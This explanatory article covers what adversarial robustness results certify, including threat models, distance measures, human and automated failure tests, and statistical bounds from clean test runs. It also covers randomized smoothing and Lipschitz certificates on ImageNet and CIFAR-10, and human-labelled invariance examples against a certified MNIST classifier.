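# Formal and human-judged threat models: what adversarial robustness results certify

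## What a robustness claim says

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep working properly while someone is trying to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates early work on such attacks to 1988. In 2004 researchers showed that simple spam filters were vulnerable to them. In 2013 two groups independently found a way to attack neural networks, and the changes made to an image could be too small for a person to see. The field now also covers language models, where the attacker writes a prompt to try to get an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold.

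Definitions of "adversarial example" vary in scope. The NIST glossary defines it as a modified test sample, so the attacker must have started from an ordinary input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a wider definition that includes any input an attacker has deliberately designed to make the model err. A spammer who composes an advertising image from scratch to get it past a filter has made an adversarial example only under the wider definition.

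Care about inputs can't protect a model from an attacker who can rewrite its weights or tamper with the software around it. So a serious robustness claim comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do, what the attacker knows, and what counts as success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. Success might mean any wrong label, or only one kind of error, such as malware passing as a harmless program. Knowledge ranges from black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, to white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's complete inner workings. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker. A defence that survives a white-box attacker also survives attackers who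 know less, but the reverse does not hold.

Every robustness claim has three parts, which are the allowed inputs, the failure test and the strength of the claim. The allowed inputs are everything the attacker may submit under the threat model. The failure test, which many papers call an oracle, is the rule, program, model or group of people that decides whether an output is a failure. The strength depends on whether the claim is a proof covering every allowed input, a statistical bound on how often failures happen, or a report that somebody searched for failures and found none.

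### Allowed inputs, and how to measure a small change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have. The most constrained attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. A looser rule permits visible changes that preserve the content. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will still watch it. A still looser rule lets the attacker build an input from scratch, provided it looks unsuspicious or carries a required payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email. The least constrained attacker may use any input, like a thief who wants to fool a stolen phone's face recognition and doesn't care what the input looks like.

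A proof needs a precisely defined set of allowed changes, and "no person could detect it" does not define one, so researchers usually use a distance instead. For example, if the pixels of a three-pixel image change from brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the individual changes are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.

- The L-infinity distance is the largest single change, here 0.4.
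- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.5.

Both are measures called Lp norms, and all the inputs within a fixed distance of a given input form an Lp ball. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.4 around a photograph contains every picture made by changing each pixel's value by at most 0.4, including those in which every pixel changes.

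The usual measure for text and computer files is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. The edit distance from "form" to "farms" is 2, one substitution and one insertion. The units may be characters, words or bytes, and a threat model has to specify which.

These distances are convenient but poor measures of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but is usually a large change in any Lp norm. In text, a small edit can also reverse the meaning. "The drug is now safe" and "the drug is not safe" are at an edit distance of 1. Small Lp balls come closest to describing attacks in which the change must be undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would face that requirement and found no compelling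 example.

Carlini and colleagues make a narrower case for Lp balls. They grant that robustness inside a ball does not imply robustness against realistic attackers, but argue that a system that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against those attackers too. They also insist that critics judge a defence by its stated terms. If a defence is claimed to be robust up to an L2 distance of 1.5, an attack that exceeds that distance does not refute the claim, even if it stays small in L-infinity, though it does reveal something useful about the system.

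### Who decides that something failed

For image classifiers, the test for failure can be a single line of code, but that test leaves out human judgment, as *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, and O(x) for the label people would give it, with a separate "garbage" value for inputs that people cannot label. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input x* where f(x*) ≠ O(x*). That definition is hard to use because evaluating O means asking people. The usual replacement starts from an input x that the model gets right and looks for an x* within distance ε of it where f(x*) ≠ f(x). This avoids asking people about x* by assuming that no change smaller than ε alters the correct label, an assumption that the mathematics does not check.

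For language models, "harmful" has no formal definition, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, which argues that adversarial research on these models is making no real progress. Early studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) used a program to check replies for set strings of text. Later studies mostly use a second language model to decide whether a reply is harmful. A person or language model in this role is called a judge.

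Rando and colleagues also explain why the limits on inputs tend to disappear at the same time. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack, so image researchers had to require the attacker's image to stay close to a starting image. With language models, a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was, and there is no natural starting point to stay close to.

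Limits on inputs and the choice of failure test are separate decisions, and researchers have made them in every combination. Both examples in the top row of the table below come from Tramèr and colleagues, who compared people's readings of altered digits with a model's formal guarantee. The text-matching studies that Rando and colleagues describe are in the lower left. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), in the lower right, proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any image.

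| | A formal rule decides | People decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited inputs** | Images of digits, each pixel moved by at most 0.4. Failure: the model's answer differs from the original image's label. | The same images and the same limit. Failure: the model's answer differs from the digit that people see. |
| **Unrestricted inputs** | Any prompt to a language model. Failure: a program matches the reply against set strings of text. | Any picture. Failure: all the human judges see a bird and the model confidently answers "bicycle", or the reverse. |

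Proofs are easiest in the top left, but most people worry about cases nearer the bottom right. Cases in the lower left show that a precise rule can measure the wrong thing. For example, Rando and colleagues observe that many automated tests count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless.

A robustness result can depend heavily on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts and scored them under three definitions. The strict score counted only harmful answers as failures, the medium score added answers that should have been refusals, and the broad score also added gibberish. Each definition gave a different failure rate and forecast of incidents for the same answers.

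### Proofs and searches

A certificate is a proof, sometimes at a stated confidence level, that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For classifiers, the usual summary figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and provably still classifies correctly under every allowed change. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity distance of 0.4. For each image in that 87%, no attacker can change the classification by altering the image within that distance. But the 87% is an average over a test set, and it is not a guarantee for any new image that hasn't been run through the certification procedure.

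Most systems have no certificate. The evidence for their robustness is that people or programs searched for inputs that cause failure, which is called red-teaming, and found few or none. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the search was. An attack that succeeds on 30% of inputs shows that the system withstands at most 70%, and a better attack can only lower that number. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that got around ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 published defences. Carlini and colleagues attribute much of this poor record to evaluators who ran existing attacks at their default settings without asking which attack would suit the particular defence.

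A determined search can be much better than random testing at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing. An attacker who can follow the model's internal calculations towards an error may find the failure quickly. If a strong attacker tries hard and finds nothing, that is decent evidence against accidental failures too. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) makes the same case for agents trained by trial and error, arguing that ordinary testing is so inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures that it can create a false sense of safety.

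### What a clean run of tests shows

Random testing does give something that a search cannot, which is a number with a known error rate. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently, runs the system on each and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

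p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive for small clinical trials where no patient suffers the side effect in question. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 tests the bound is close to 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use, under regulatory requirements, for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

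After 1,000 tests with no failures, a failure rate as high as 0.3% is still possible at 95% confidence. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all 1,000 tests less than one time in twenty.

When some tests do fail, the same reasoning applied to the binomial distribution gives the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. For a one-sided 95% bound, its upper end is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. One failure in 1,000 tests raises this bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%. "Exact" means that the interval contains the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level, and it is often wider than it needs to be. Some authors prefer a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between its two ends. When no test fails, its upper end is about 3.7/n, a little higher than the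 one-sided 3/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided interval.

These figures apply only to the distribution the test inputs came from. If the 1,000 inputs were ordinary customers' questions, the 0.3% applies to similar questions. Attackers do not draw questions at random. If one prompt in a billion reliably makes a model fail, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

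*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three requirements for a safety evaluation: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment, and a pass must reflect some general property of the system rather than training to pass that test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) relaxes these conditions somewhat. It bounds the chance of a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, and the bound stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. The bound can also allow for a difference between test and deployment inputs, but only if that difference is known, and testers generally don't know what inputs a future attacker will choose.

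### Catastrophic behaviour

Catastrophic behaviour here means behaviour with an outcome so bad that even one occurrence is unacceptable. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system classifies the road ahead as clear, with high confidence, when somebody is standing in front of the car. Researchers call the goal of preventing even one such failure high-stakes reliability, and Redwood Research attempted it with a filter for text about injuries.

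By that standard, a failure rate of 0.3% is far too high. The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of uses, so a million uses could produce 3,000 failures. To keep the chance of even one failure in a million independent uses below 1%, the rate must be under about one in 100 million. Showing that by the rule of three would take about 300 million tests without a failure, all drawn from the distribution the system will face in use. This is why a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can rarely rest on a test score alone.

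The same questions apply to any robustness result, whichever cell of the table it falls in:

1. Which inputs may the attacker submit, and what does the attacker know?
2. Who or what decides that a failure has occurred, and does that decision match what people actually care about?
3. Is the claim a proof, a statistical bound or a search that found nothing, and over which inputs does it hold?
4. What is still missing from a guarantee that catastrophic behaviour will not happen even once?

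## Small pixel changes: randomized smoothing on ImageNet

ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs for models to sort into 1,000 classes. Until about 2019, the networks that did this well were too large for most methods of proving robustness. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) instead proved robustness for a new classifier built from a network's votes on noisy copies of an image. Other researchers had already proposed this technique, called randomized smoothing, and proved weaker guarantees for it. Cohen and colleagues found the strongest guarantee that the votes alone can support.

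The attacker in this threat model receives an ordinary photograph, may know everything about the model, and may change the pixels by up to a fixed L2 distance. The attack succeeds if the model's label changes, which a program can check.

### From votes to a radius

Randomized smoothing turns any image classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a photograph, runs the base classifier on the result, and repeats this many times. It returns the class that comes up most often.

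Let p be a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 99% of the probability lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If p is one half or less, the procedure abstains. (The full theorem also uses the runner-up's probability and can give a larger radius. The simple version assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival.)

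To see where the formula comes from, suppose the winning class is "dog" and the attacker shifts the photograph by δ, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ too. The base classifier labels 99% of the original cloud "dog", but we don't know where the other 1% lies, so we have to assume the worst arrangement. That arrangement puts the 1% where the shifted cloud is densest compared with the original one, because this removes the most "dog" votes after the shift. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, that density ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. So the worst 1% is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, here at right angles to δ. Statisticians use the same argument, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

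The problem now has one dimension instead of 150,528 (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). The boundary starts 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. Shifting the image a distance d towards the boundary moves the centre d/σ standard deviations closer, so the worst-case "dog" share is Φ(2.33 − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the votes for "dog", and a shift of 1.0 leaves at least 63%. The guarantee ends at a shift of 1.16, where the worst case is an even split.

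The proof makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so it works for networks of any size. Its guarantee can't be extended beyond R without knowing more about the network. Cohen and colleagues show that for any larger change, some base classifier would produce the same vote shares on the original photograph but give a different answer on the changed one.

### How large a radius can be

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then classify 100,000 fresh copies and compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p with an error probability of 0.001. For a lower bound of 0.99, the network must assign about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies to the winning class.

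If the vote is unanimous, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, by the same reasoning as for a clean run of tests. That corresponds to 3.81 standard deviations, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius can't exceed about 1.9. Even a classifier that answers "dog" to every image would get no more than this, although its true radius is infinite. Raising the limit from 3.8σ to 5σ would take about 24 million noisy copies of each photograph instead of 100,000.

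More noise also raises the limit, but too much destroys the information that identifies the class, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of unmodified photographs correctly at σ = 0.25, but only 44% at σ = 1.

These radii are small. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white in all three colour channels has an L2 size of √3, or 1.73, and brightening the whole photograph by one step out of 255 has an L2 size of 1.52. Both exceed the certified radius of 1.16 in the example above. The classifier's prediction may well stay the same under either change, but the certificate does not guarantee it. The noise is far larger than either change, with a typical L2 size of about 194 at σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of it as drowning out the attacker's small change.

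### Proofs without sampling

Other certificates use no random noise and have no probability of error. The most direct approach is to search every possibility with a solver. However, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that this problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore use methods that sometimes fail to certify a robust prediction.

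Bound propagation is one of these methods. It starts with the range of values that each pixel could take and works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and an attacker who may change each by up to 0.05. The pixels then lie in [0.45, 0.55] and [0.15, 0.25]. Let the first layer have two units:

- h₁ = x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ highest, so it lies in [0.20, 0.40].
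- h₂ = x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.60, 0.80].

A common next step, called ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Neither range includes a negative value, so ReLU changes nothing here. Suppose the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat" is h₁ + h₂ − 0.7. Adding the ranges and subtracting 0.7 gives [0.10, 0.50]. The lowest value is above zero, so no allowed change can make "cat" score higher than "dog".

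If the attacker may change each pixel by 0.1, the same steps give [0.10, 0.50] for h₁, [0.50, 0.90] for h₂ and [−0.10, 0.70] for the difference in scores. The lower end is negative, so there is no certificate. But the prediction is still robust, because the difference simplifies to 2x₁ − 0.7, which never falls below 0.1. The computed bound is too loose because the method allows x₂ to be high in one unit while it is low in the other. Such errors build up over many layers, and more refined versions of the method reduce them by tracking how units depend on each other.

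With more than two classes, an image is certified only if the correct class is guaranteed to score higher than every other class. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies this rule to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, by requiring a positive lower bound on the difference in scores between the correct class and each of the other nine. Researchers still mostly work at this smaller scale. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, tests its training method on seven-layer networks, with L-infinity radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

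A second family of methods limits how fast the network's scores can change. If a function's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, L is a Lipschitz constant of the function. If a classifier's scores have a known L, the top class's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2 × L, is a certified L2 radius. Computing it takes one run of the network. Brau and colleagues show why a large lead alone guarantees little. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 disappeared within a distance of about 0.07, while a network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

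Brau and colleagues also point out that randomized smoothing works in the same way. The winning class's vote share p, expressed as a number of standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(p), can fall by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In the example, it starts at 2.33 and falls by at most 2 per unit, so it can't reach zero, an even split, within a distance of 1.16.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 127/255, or about 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reached 71%, the best-known later figure, at the same radius without training any new model. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, to clean up each noisy copy before an off-the-shelf classifier labelled it. The theorem still applies because the diffusion model and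 the classifier together count as the base classifier.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) surpassed that 71% in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives slightly wrong images. They searched for the noise that misleads the classifier most and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares these three smoothing results on ImageNet with the best deterministic result, from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which built Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters.

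| L2 radius | Smoothing, 2019 | Smoothing, 2022 | Smoothing, 2025 | Lipschitz network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% | – |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% | 22.4% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38.1% | 56% | – |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% | – |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% | – |

The 2025 figures are less precise than they look because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet photographs. The exact 95% interval around 74 out of 100 runs from about 64% to 82%, which includes the older 71%. Their comparison with the earlier method is more informative. Using a smaller classifier than the one used in 2022, they found that the earlier method certified 62% at radius 0.5 without extra training and 68% with it. The gain from the new training was therefore about six points at that radius, one point at radius 2.0 and seven at 3.0.

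The 2025 method may not lead at every radius. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists *DensePure*, a slower method from 2022, at 67.0% and 42.2% on ImageNet, apparently at radii 1.0 and 2.0. Both figures are slightly higher than the 2025 method's. Newer methods also don't always score higher. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports beating all its chosen baselines on ImageNet with 32.7% at radius 1.5, where Hedayatnia and colleagues had 56%.

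On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 54.6% of 500 images at radius 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0. Researchers usually test Lipschitz networks at smaller radii. Using extra generated training images, Hu and colleagues certified 81.7% at 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). On ImageNet, they certified 41.2% at 36/255. The deterministic proofs for Lipschitz networks give much lower accuracy at larger radii, but they take much less computation.

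Smoothing is slow because each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet photographs with Cohen and colleagues' procedure at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Denoising in many steps takes far longer. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) measured 52 minutes for a single photograph with *DensePure*, using 10,000 noisy copies. Their own model, which learns to classify noisy images directly, certified 5.3% more on average than the 2022 diffusion method, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

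### What exactly is certified

For one photograph, the certificate means that, with 99.9% confidence, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within distance R. As Brau and colleagues stress, this prediction is stable but may still be wrong. A classifier that confidently calls a dog a cat can receive a certificate for "cat". Certified accuracy can exclude such cases only because the test photographs come with correct labels, which new photographs in use lack. The calculation also relies on the correct label being the same for every image within distance R, which was not true for the certified digit classifier in the next section.

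The 99.9% confidence level applies to each photograph separately, so among 50,000 certified photographs, up to 50 certificates could be false on average. That error rate is good for a benchmark but too high for a system that must never fail.

The guarantee also applies to an ideal majority vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but a working system can only sample finitely many. Cohen and colleagues' prediction program used as few as 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds per photograph, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The program declines to answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ordinary photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this without contradicting the theorem by finding a change inside the ball that makes the vote nearly even, so that the program often declines to answer. That may be harmless in a photo library, but it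 is a problem for a car's vision system, which has to decide whether to brake.

Deterministic certificates avoid sampling error but still depend on software that does the arithmetic correctly. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers formally checked a certifier for Lipschitz networks and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42% of a handwritten-digit test set at an L2 radius of 1.58, although nearly all of those images had adversarial examples within that distance.

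Two gaps would remain even with perfect software. First, at radius 0.5, the best recent results leave about a quarter of photographs without a certificate, and an attacker who can choose the photograph will choose one of those. Second, the changes that matter for a car's camera, such as glare, rain or a pedestrian in an unusual pose, usually alter an image by much more than an L2 distance of 3, roughly the effect of brightening every pixel by two steps out of 255. Other kinds of noise can certify against other changes, as random deletion does for edits to computer files, but each certificate covers only the changes that someone defined in advance.

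### Whether anyone attacks this way

Gilmer and colleagues published their critique in 2018, shortly before these results, but it applies directly to them. They found more than fifty papers that use what they call the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen example and may change it only within a small Lp ball. Many of the papers described this as a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues examined the papers' motivating scenarios and asked whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose this method.

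The most common story was about an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. An attacker who wants a crash could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. In another story, a driver alters a number plate to fool a traffic camera. People can review the photographs, so the driver would do better to use a spray that makes the plate unreadable to people too.

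Gilmer and colleagues also describe the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets the example wrong. Many defences, including smoothing, make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. At the noise level used for the larger radii, the 2022 diffusion method correctly labelled only 60% of unmodified photographs, while its underlying classifier scored 88.6% without noise. An attacker who could submit any photograph would succeed about 40% of the time without altering it.

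They also ran a small experiment on a digit classifier that nobody had yet broken at its stated L-infinity distance of 0.3. They let the attacker change background pixels by any amount, provided the digit stayed readable, and the classifier got every image wrong. A cruder attack drew a random line across the image, and half the time it found an error within six tries.

Some of the best replies come from the same paper, in which Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about the test set attack. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. The right trade-off then depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison, a defence that lowered ordinary accuracy was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a fair answer for systems under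 constant attack, but it still assumes that attackers keep their pixel changes within the norm ball.

Goodfellow also defended small changes as basic research into how networks generalize to inputs they did not see in training. Gilmer and colleagues accept this reason. They note that much of the research grew out of the finding, made without a security motive, that a network can give different labels to two pictures that look identical to a person. They recommend that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning. Randomized smoothing fits that description well, since it turns resisting an attacker into the ordinary problem of classifying noisy images accurately.

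Another argument for Lp balls is that they make a convenient test problem, because a program can do all the scoring. Goodfellow and others proposed the problem for this reason, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the solutions mostly have not carried over, because the best ones are optimized for the ball. They also object that stronger attacks later broke many defences. Certificates answer this second objection, because no stronger attack can lower a correctly certified figure.

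A few real attackers have a reason to keep their changes small. Some ad-blockers recognize advertisements by how they look, and an advertiser trying to evade one also wants people to see the advertisement as designed. This case is closer to the standard rules than the stop sign is, but the advertiser only prefers a subtle change and does not need one. If a change inside the ball fails, a new border or background might work, and either would be far outside any radius in the table.

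## The certified digit classifier that people disagreed with

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the correct label stays the same throughout a certified ball by asking people to label images from inside it. They used MNIST, a benchmark of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, because it was then the only image benchmark on which models could withstand substantial changes to an image.

### Two kinds of error

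As before, f(x) is the model's answer to image x, and O(x) is the label people would give it. Tramèr and colleagues start from an image x that the model gets right and define two kinds of adversarial example x*, both within distance ε of x:

- In a **sensitivity adversarial example**, the usual kind, f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- In an **invariance adversarial example**, f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is a real label, not "garbage". People now see a different digit, but the model gives the same answer as before.

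Without the limit ε, any 3 that the model happened to misread as an 8 would count as an altered version of every 8.

A certificate rules out sensitivity examples, but a model can qualify for one by ignoring things that people notice. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop version of the same research, describes an extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same label. No attacker can change the label, so the classifier is perfectly robust in the formal sense. A more realistic classifier rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so a change of 0.4 rarely pushes one past the halfway point. But if somebody draws an extra stroke in dark grey (brightness 0.4), people see the stroke and the classifier rounds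 it away.

### What people saw

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that took a test digit and searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, after trying small rotations, shifts and changes of size. The program then moved each pixel's value in the test digit towards its value in that image, by no more than the limit. It made 100 altered digits for each limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

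Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image chose the same new digit. Carelessness can't explain the results, because everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Limit on the change | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by at most 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
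| Each pixel by at most 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| Few pixels (about 26 of 784), each by any amount | 55% | – |

The 55% in the last row may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues count 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107. Jacobsen and colleagues list 48 images with a new label, which brings the total to 100.

The researchers then tested the digit classifier that had a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity distance of 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images within that distance, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. There were only 50 of these images, so the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 24%, which is far below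 87%.

An undefended network did better on this test. On the automated images at 0.4 that people labelled differently from the originals, it agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one of the models built to resist L-infinity changes. But the undefended network is no safer overall, since a standard attack with a limit of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Why the proof is still valid

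The certificate guarantees only that the model's output f(x*) stays the same throughout the ball, so human judgments about the altered images cannot refute it. A user wants f(x*) to match the human label O(x*), which follows only if people would give every image in the ball the original label. If they would label an image differently, the certificate proves that the model misclassifies it. For example, if the ball around a certified 3 contains an image that people read as a 5, the model must classify that image as a 3.

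Such a model can still do well on a benchmark, as Tramèr and colleagues show with a toy problem. Each input has a feature x₁, equal to +½ or −½, whose sign is the correct label. A second feature x₂, equal to +1 or −1, has little to do with the label in general, but in the curated benchmark data it nearly always has the same sign as x₁. A model that uses only x₂ scores almost 100%, and no attacker who changes each feature by at most 0.99 can alter its answer. But such an attacker can reverse the correct label by changing x₁ by slightly more than ½, and the model's answer stays the same. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may act like x₂, because it predicts the digit 8 fairly well.

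### Could a better distance solve this?

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if any two images with the same label are closer together than any two with different labels that share one of those images. In symbols, if O(x) = O(x₁) and O(x) ≠ O(x₂), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂). Their Lemma 4 proves that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof has two halves:

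1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Store one example of each digit, ten images in all. A new image that people read as a 3 must be closer to the stored 3 than to any other stored image, so choosing the nearest one always gives the right label.
2. Suppose instead that we have a perfect classifier. Set the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

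Anyone who could define the ideal ball would already have solved the problem the certificate was meant to help with. With a distance that doesn't match human judgment, any radius is a compromise. For example, shifting a digit sideways by one pixel is an L-infinity change close to 1, although people still read the same digit, while a change of 0.4 can be enough to turn a 3 into a 5. Any ball around the original 3 that is large enough to include the shifted 3 therefore also includes the 5.

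The lemma has limited consequences for certificates because alignment is a much stronger condition than certification requires. Alignment requires every 3, however it is written, to be closer to every other 3 than to any other digit. A certificate requires only that the images within its radius share a label, which any ordinary norm can satisfy if the radius is small enough. The lemma does rule out an easy way to cover every harmless change while excluding all other changes.

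### Smaller radii and other images

One remedy is to certify a smaller radius. Lowering the limit from 0.4 to 0.3 cut the share of successful hand-made alterations from 88% to 26%, and a lower limit would presumably cut it further. However, robustness tends to stop at the radius a model was trained for. Tramèr and colleagues trained one model on digits attacked with a limit of 0.3. It classified 92% of digits correctly under attack at that limit but only 7% at 0.4, even though many changes of that size leave the digit readable.

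They also found that even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended model did. But they tested this on digits altered by 0.3 or more, well outside those models' stated radius, so the result doesn't contradict the developers' claims. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still lists as an open question whether robustness to small changes extends to large changes that leave a model's answer the same.

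Another objection is that MNIST is unusual, because its digits are nearly black and white on a plain background and nobody has certified photographs at anything like 0.4. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity distance of 8/255, a radius that researchers also use for certificates. Their best model withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of 10,000 images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled it. By their criteria, 727 no longer showed the original class clearly enough to count.

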